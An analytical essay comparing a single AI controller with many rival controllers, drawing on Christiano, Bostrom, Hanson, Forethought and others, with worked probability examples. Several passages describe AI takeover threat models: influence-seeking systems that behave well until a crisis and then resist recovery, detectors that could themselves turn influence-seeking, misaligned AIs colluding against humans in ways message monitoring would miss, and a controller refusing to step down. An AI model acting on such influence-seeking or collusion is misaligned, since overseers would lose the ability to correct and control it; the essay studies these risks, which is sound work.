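AI training tries many patterns of behaviour and keeps those that score well. Some patterns might seek influence for its own sake, and these would also score well, because doing a job well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such patterns, but thought it very plausible that it would by default. They would behave well as long as existing institutions rewarded them for it.

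Society might eventually depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could then make a few systems misbehave. Their failures would add to the disruption, pushing more systems further from their training conditions. Influence-seeking systems would also have less reason to cooperate, because they would be more interested in who held power after the catastrophe. Christiano called the result a correlated automation failure.

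Whether such a sequence stops depends on how many further failures each failure causes. Suppose one of ten controllers fails, and this gives each of the other nine a 5 percent chance of failing too. The first failure then causes 0.45 further failures on average, and causes none 63 percent of the time. If the chance is 20 percent, it causes 1.8 on average, and causes none only 13 percent of the time. When each failure causes more than one other on average, the sequence can spread to most of the ten controllers, even if no two share a flaw.

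Christiano doubted that a world of many systems would offer much protection, because a messy, distributed world gives influence-seekers more opportunities. Anything meant to detect and suppress them has to understand them better than they understand it. Once influence-seekers are more sophisticated than people, the detectors will have to be AI systems, and training could make those systems seek influence too. Like Manheim, he thought that preventing small failures could remove useful warnings.

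Recovery would be especially difficult after a correlated automation failure, because people would face powerful systems that were trying to keep their influence. The engineers who repaired computers after the CrowdStrike outage faced no such opposition from the faulty program. Christiano thought that people could reduce the danger by depending less on fragile machines, but that this might be very expensive.

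### Rivals that fight, collude or cut corners

Ten controllers could also do harm even if none of them is faulty. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, warn that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, so testing each one alone is not enough. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of pricing programs that each do their job well but have learned, without explicit communication, to keep prices above the competitive level.

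The worst case is a war between controllers that destroys everyone. If a tenth of flaws are shared and all other damage is contained, ten controllers have a 0.2 percent chance of total loss, compared with 2 percent for a single controller. Ten controllers form 45 pairs, so a 1 in 2,500 chance of such a war for each pair would cancel the entire 1.8-point advantage.

Similar systems could still go to war. Hubinger expected AIs with much the same design to coordinate easily, but his critic pointed out that people are also very similar and still fail to cooperate. Even two identical controllers could fight over a river if each aimed to supply its own region.

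Cooperation can emerge among rivals, but according to Trivedi and colleagues it needs repeated dealings between partners who can identify one another, ways to build a reputation and punish cheating, and enough time for these to work before the damage accumulates. They argue that AI agents often fail to meet these conditions because they can act anonymously or through intermediaries. Ten regional controllers would be in a better position, since each would know the other nine and deal with them constantly, but punishing a cheat afterwards would not help if the first betrayal were fatal.

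Too much cooperation between AIs could also be dangerous. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum post, argues that AIs with different goals could join forces against people without ever discussing it. It compares them to two criminals whose agreed alibi is that they were at a café. If they know each other well enough, each can guess what the other will tell the police about the food. Very capable AIs might predict one another this way, so monitoring their messages would not reveal the plot. Each AI would still have to expect to do better by joining than by warning people, and AIs with very different goals might have good reason to distrust one another.

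Competition could also make every controller less safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) discusses a game in which developers race to build a transformative AI, and safety precautions slow them down. Suppose two equally capable developers each value winning at 1, losing to a safe rival at 0.5, and a disaster at 0. If both take every precaution, each wins half the time and expects 0.75. If one accepts a 5 percent risk of disaster to be sure of finishing first, its expected value rises to 0.95. If its rival does the same, their chances of winning are equal again, but each now expects only 0.71, and both still have reason to cut precautions further.

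Developers could run the same race to create a singleton, so the danger is not unique to a world of many systems. But an established singleton could end the race, whereas rival controllers might repeat it with every upgrade. This might double each rival's chance of a fatal flaw to 4 percent, while the singleton's stayed at 2 percent. If a tenth of the flaws were shared, ten rivals would then be safer than the singleton only if fewer than about one in 22 local failures spread to everyone, compared with one in ten without the extra risk.

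Competition can itself be a common cause of failure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that even if every AI does what its users intend, competition may lead people to hand AI more and more power, until society no longer responds to human wishes. A region that refused might fall behind, so all ten could end up in the same position even with different controllers.

### What containment requires

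A world of many systems can contain the damage from a fatal flaw only if some of those systems do not share it. Separate ownership does not guarantee this. Chin and colleagues suggest borrowing from bank regulation, which imposes stricter requirements on banks as they become more important to the financial system. Regulators keep the highest category empty to deter banks from growing into it. Governments could similarly make it expensive for an AI company to become indispensable.

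The systems also need barriers between them. A region that can grow its own food and run its own power grid is more likely to survive its neighbour's collapse. This independence is expensive in ordinary years, and trade gives each region a reason to give it up.

The survivors must be able to resist a hostile system and repair the damage it has done. Resistance requires strength, but the weapons that let nine regions stop the tenth could also let any one of them destroy the rest. An agreement to develop only defensive technology would help, if the regions could check that everyone kept to it. Repair requires people, records and equipment that do not depend on the faulty system. The survivors must also be willing to help, and they may not be if they are rivals.

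Finally, if a fault can cross a border in two days and the neighbours need three to notice it, they will close the border too late. Automatic barriers can act sooner, as they did when the lines between Spain and France disconnected in the 2025 blackout, but they may also cut a region off when nothing is wrong or when it most needs help.

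## Does the coordination a single controller brings outweigh the risk?

Barriers and outsiders help a world with many independent powers survive a disaster once it has begun. A single controller might prevent some of those disasters, because they come from competition between powers that would all prefer to stop competing. Bostrom based his case for a good singleton on such coordination problems, which independent powers may be unable to solve.

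### Races that nobody can afford to leave

Ten regional controllers might all prefer a world without some new weapon, yet each might still build it for fear that the others would. Bostrom pointed out that an arms race is expensive even if it never leads to war. If every region spends a tenth of its output on weapons that only cancel each other out, the world is a tenth poorer and no safer. A single controller would avoid this expense because it would have no rival to arm against.

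Bostrom expected a similar problem in space. In an earlier model by the economist Robin Hanson, colonists competing without a singleton would burn up the resources they were racing to claim. A colonist that turned most of one star system into fuel might reach the next before a thriftier rival. A singleton could travel more slowly and waste less.

Competition can also change what kinds of beings exist, and Bostrom saw no firm reason to think that evolution always leads somewhere desirable. Two kinds of digital worker might copy themselves, with one multiplying 1 percent a year more slowly because it spends a little time on music. If they started in equal numbers, the kind that only works would outnumber the other by about 21,000 to one after a thousand years. A singleton could change which traits spread, for example by taxing the workers that never stop.

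Coordination can fail without weapons or bad intentions. Trivedi and colleagues imagine three competing AI booking services in San Francisco that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't dine, although every system worked as intended.

A singleton would bring these benefits only if it had suitable goals. One whose only goal was growth might strip the star systems of their resources even with no rivals to race against.

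### Technologies that one actor could use against everyone

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if they had been easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asked what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 such people.

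Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing illegal things, nothing can reliably make states cooperate, and people have widely varying motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

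He distinguished four ways in which a technology could be a black ball, and a singleton would not help equally with all of them.

| How the danger arises | Bostrom's example | What a singleton could do |
|---|---|---|
| A few people can cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Watch people closely enough to stop an attempt |
| Powerful states gain by attacking first | Nuclear forces that a surprise attack could wipe out | Dismantle the weapons and inspect for new ones |
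| Very many people each do slight damage | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | Make everyone cut emissions |
| Nobody foresees the danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Study it for longer, but perhaps make the same mistake |

The last row again raises the problem of the hidden flaw. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would explode with a force of 6 megatons, or 8 at most. The force was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. An earlier wartime calculation, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, was correct. The scientists who made it feared that Germany would get the bomb first. A singleton could spend ten years resolving a 1 percent doubt about such a calculation, but it would go ahead if it had no doubt.

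For the first row, Bostrom thought that persuasion would achieve little. Nobody knows how many dangerous people it would take to devastate civilization with a given technology. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of several factors of ten below the present total of such people, halving that total helps in only 10 percent of cases for three factors of ten and 5 percent for six, which matches his estimate.

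He therefore considered constant surveillance. In his example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculated that this would cost less than 1 percent of world output, assuming about $140 per person a year. He also acknowledged that strong global governance could create a single point of failure, and he did not judge whether the benefits outweighed the dangers.

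Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had seen no data showing that small groups were becoming more destructive. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone can't kill more people today than one could 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, had looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors can do and found none. Hanson also warned that extreme cases make bad policy, since people can invent equally extreme stories in which too much government destroys the world.

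The lack of a trend is good evidence against a steady increase in danger, but weaker evidence about a single invention that nobody has made yet. Bostrom's thought experiment describes what a black ball would be like but gives no reason to think that the urn contains one.

Other critics looked for ways to reduce the danger without a world government. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposed mapping possible technologies in advance, to identify those that could destroy civilization before anyone develops them. He also suggested that totalitarian control creates some of the people who want to destroy civilization. The effect is named after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. A fictional example doesn't show how often this happens. But universal surveillance would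 be less useful if it increased the number of people it had to stop.

### When one optimist is enough

A disaster can happen without anyone intending it. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, thinking they would do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

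Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why such mistakes are likely even if everyone means well. Suppose N agents can each take some action, and its true value to the world is V, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each agent estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, then

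P(at least one acts) = 1 − F(−V)^N.

The table applies this to a harmful action with V = −1, where the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Agents able to act | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The agents are not biased towards acting. The harm comes from letting the most optimistic of them decide for everyone.

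A singleton that made one estimate would take the harmful action 16 percent of the time, which is far better than 97 percent. But five agents who made separate estimates and followed a majority vote would take it only 3 percent of the time. The curse is therefore a good argument for making such decisions jointly, but not for having only one agent consider them. If all five agents relied on the same AI model and made the same error, however, they would take the action 16 percent of the time, with or without a vote.

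Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents should be less willing to act alone when others could have acted and chose not to. Their example is from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend experiments on combining DNA from different organisms. The agreement did not require a world government, and it held until a conference at Asilomar produced safety guidelines in February 1975.

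Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that existing institutions often keep the curse under control. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on even if it might have side effects, because later trials are designed to find them. He expects the curse to do the most harm where risks are rare and extreme, regulation is weak and the technology is new, and he thinks future AI will meet all three conditions.

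*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone has often done great good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle of conformity might not have improved history, though they suggest that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures. A singleton that could stop the next Thomas Austin could also stop the next Semmelweis, and it might silence someone who had noticed a flaw in the singleton itself.

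### Decay and drift

Even a controller that avoids every sudden failure could gradually get worse. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson argues that many large, unified systems decay with age. As programmers add features to software, separate parts come to depend on each other, and each further change becomes harder. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but people usually end up discarding it and writing a new system. Legal codes also grow more tangled, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall.

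Competition lets something new replace what has decayed. Industries with many firms keep improving even though individual firms don't, and life on Earth has kept spreading although organisms die. A world government would have no competitor to replace it. Hanson asks whether a very simple and modular government might avoid this problem, but does not claim to know.

These comparisons are suggestive, but they come from systems made by people or evolution. An AI controller could rewrite its own software from scratch far more easily than any company can. Replacing its goals or its highest authority might be harder, and those are the parts a rival would otherwise have challenged.

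The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that dictatorships need successors who still believe in the system, but that a dictatorship with free neighbours has to expose its future leaders to foreign ideas or fall behind. He concluded that the great political danger was movement towards world government, which would remove the neighbours. A machine that never died would not have the problem of finding a successor.

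Hanson also worries about culture. *Our Big Oops* argues that cultures stay well adapted only if there are many of them and the failures die out quickly enough to keep up with change. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often destroyed the ones that had gone wrong. Today the world's elites share a single culture, which changes fast and faces little such pressure. Hanson thinks this culture has been drifting into harmful habits, most plausibly having too few children, and he expects the population and then innovation to decline.

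Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* finds the prediction about innovation the weakest part of Hanson's argument. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, but Charles Jones, who developed one of them, said his results were not a forecast. AI could do the work of the inventors a smaller population would lack, but it would not bring back lost cultures and might make cultural drift worse.

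By Hanson's account, drift is already under way in a world of nearly 200 countries, so it would be a problem even without a singleton. A controller could counter drift by protecting societies that lived differently, but it could also make drift permanent. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson imagines a very capable world government that aims to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might prevent any rival from arising while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction.

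### A break-even calculation

Three probabilities are enough to roughly compare the danger of a hidden flaw with the danger of failed coordination. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates, and c and r have new meanings.

- s is the chance that the controller's design has a fatal flaw.
- c is the chance that a plural world destroys itself through failed coordination.
- r is the chance that a fatal flaw of this kind would also defeat a plural world.

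The singleton is lost with probability s. A plural world is lost if coordination fails, or if coordination succeeds but a flaw defeats it anyway, so its total risk is c + (1 − c)rs. The singleton is safer when s is smaller than this, which means

s < c / (1 − r(1 − c)).

The table gives the highest value of s at which a singleton is still the safer choice.

| | c = 1% | c = 5% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
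| r = 0 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| r = 0.5 | 2% | 9.5% | 33% |
| r = 0.9 | 9% | 34% | 71% |
| r = 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If flaws never defeat a plural world, the comparison is between s and c. If they always do, a plural world has all the risk of a singleton plus the risk of failed coordination, so the singleton is safer whatever its design.

Similarity among rivals therefore favours the singleton. With c at 5 percent and s at 20 percent, a plural world of fairly different systems (r = 0.5) has a total risk of 14.5 percent and is safer than a singleton. If the systems are nearly alike (r = 0.9), they barely protect the world from each other's flaws but can still fight, so the total risk rises to 22 percent and the singleton is safer.

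Similar systems might also cooperate more easily, as Hubinger expected, which would have the opposite effect. If greater similarity raised r from 0.5 to 0.9 but cut c from 5 percent to 1 percent, the break-even value of s would only fall from 9.5 percent to 9.2 percent.

The calculation treats every loss as final. If half of all coordination failures left survivors who could rebuild, c would effectively fall from 5 to 2.5 percent, and with r at 0.5 the break-even value would drop from 9.5 to about 5 percent. People in other regions could rebuild after a war that spared them, but a singleton's failure might leave nobody outside it to do so.

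It also leaves out how the risk of war accumulates over time. A controller either has a particular founding flaw or does not, but separate powers can go to war in any century. A 5 percent risk of war per century compounds to about 40 percent over a thousand years, which strengthens the long-run case for a single controller.

The coordination a single controller brings is not a reason to create one soon, because a world without one can still create it later, while a single controller might last for ever. Suppose that the best design available today has a 20 percent chance of a fatal flaw, and that another century of research would halve that chance. Waiting would then carry a total risk of 14.5 percent, assuming a 5 percent chance that coordination fails in the meantime and ignoring any other danger in that century. If the research cut the chance of a flaw only to 16 percent, waiting would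 be slightly riskier than going ahead.

Finally, the quality of what survives matters too. A singleton could last for a million years as a tyranny, and a plural world could survive while wasting most of its resources on weapons. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* compares centralization to giving all of one's money to one investment manager instead of dividing it among several equally able ones. The average return is the same, but the results vary more. With ten managers whose results are unrelated, the spread is about a third as wide as with one, so very bad results are much rarer.

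### Central control of a few dangers

One controller could have authority over a few extreme dangers while separate powers ran everything else. Bostrom's hypothesis supports nothing broader. It is a reason to want institutions that can prevent wars between great powers and control black-ball technologies, but not a reason to put the same institutions in charge of farming or schools.

Some safeguards would not need a world government. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. A flaw in the screening system might let a dangerous order through, but it could not stop food deliveries. Such narrow control limits what one flaw can affect, though it protects only against dangers that somebody has thought of.

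A narrow controller might not stay narrow, because a system able to watch everyone for signs of a biological attack could also watch for signs of dissent. Bostrom proposes that such a system operate only with the permission of several independent parties. Requiring more of them to agree makes abuse less likely, but makes the system more likely to fail to start in an emergency. Suppose there are five parties, each with a 10 percent chance of being corrupt and a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing in an emergency. If all five must agree, the chance of abuse is one in 100,000, but the system fails to start in 41 percent of emergencies. If any three are enough, both chances are a little under 1 percent. These figures assume that the parties fail independently, which would be doubtful if they all took advice from the same AI.

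Recent debate about how to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, raises the same issue on a smaller scale. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, asks whether Western countries should merge their AGI efforts. Forethought found the answer very unclear, but tentatively guessed that merging would be worse because it would concentrate power.

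A merged project would remove some races but not all. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* points out that teams inside one project could still race each other, that regulation could slow several projects without merging them, and that competitors have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems. A single project would lose that scrutiny. It would still have foreign rivals, so it would not be a singleton.

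Governments could limit the concentration of power by confining a single project to the expensive first stage of training and letting private companies compete to adapt the resulting model. This would divide power among several owners, but the monoculture would remain because every company's product would come from the same original model.

### Agreements between separate systems

Separate powers could instead bind themselves by agreement, as countries did to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The record on nuclear weapons is much worse. Bostrom notes that both superpowers accepted that they risked annihilation, yet their stockpiles reached 70,000 warheads, and decades of negotiation achieved only limited disarmament. A new technology might also leave only days to reach an agreement.

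When an agreement requires everyone's consent, the most pessimistic member decides, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, for example, can veto a resolution. If five members judged a good proposal with errors as large as those in the earlier example, at least one would wrongly veto it 58 percent of the time. Majority voting avoids this problem, but a powerful state may refuse to obey a majority. Trivedi and colleagues add that an arrangement keeps working only while its members accept it as legitimate, and that members who lose any real say in it will resist or leave.

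Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if AI began to improve itself very quickly. The first project to build AGI might then become the world's government in practice, even if no one planned it. Forethought therefore proposes that such a project belong to several countries and hold power only for a limited time. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty. Forethought has also discussed modelling the project on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, which would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon.

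A time limit would address one of the worst features of a singleton, its permanence. People could discover slow-acting flaws and correct them when the arrangement came up for renewal. The limit would not protect against a flaw that caused harm before then, and a controller with a mistaken goal might have both the reason and the power to refuse to step down.

### One controller built from different designs

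The remaining possibility is a single controller built from components of different designs, perhaps from different developers. This would keep the benefits of coordination and make it less likely that one programming mistake disables everything, though separately designed components fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The components would still pursue the same goals. They would also need an arbiter to settle their disagreements, and a fault in it could produce a wrong result even if every component were correct. A very simple arbiter might be provably free of coding errors, but it could only count votes. Judging which of two economic policies is wiser requires a more complicated one.

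How much mixing designs helps depends on where the flaws are. Say a controller has a 10 percent chance of a fatal flaw, with 4 percentage points from its goals, 1 from its arbiter and 5 from its components. If mixing designs removed nine-tenths of the risk from the components, the total would fall to 5.5 percent. With c at 5 percent and r at 0.5, that would make the singleton safer than a plural world instead of slightly more dangerous. But if the goals accounted for 9 of the 10 points, mixing designs could remove at most 1.
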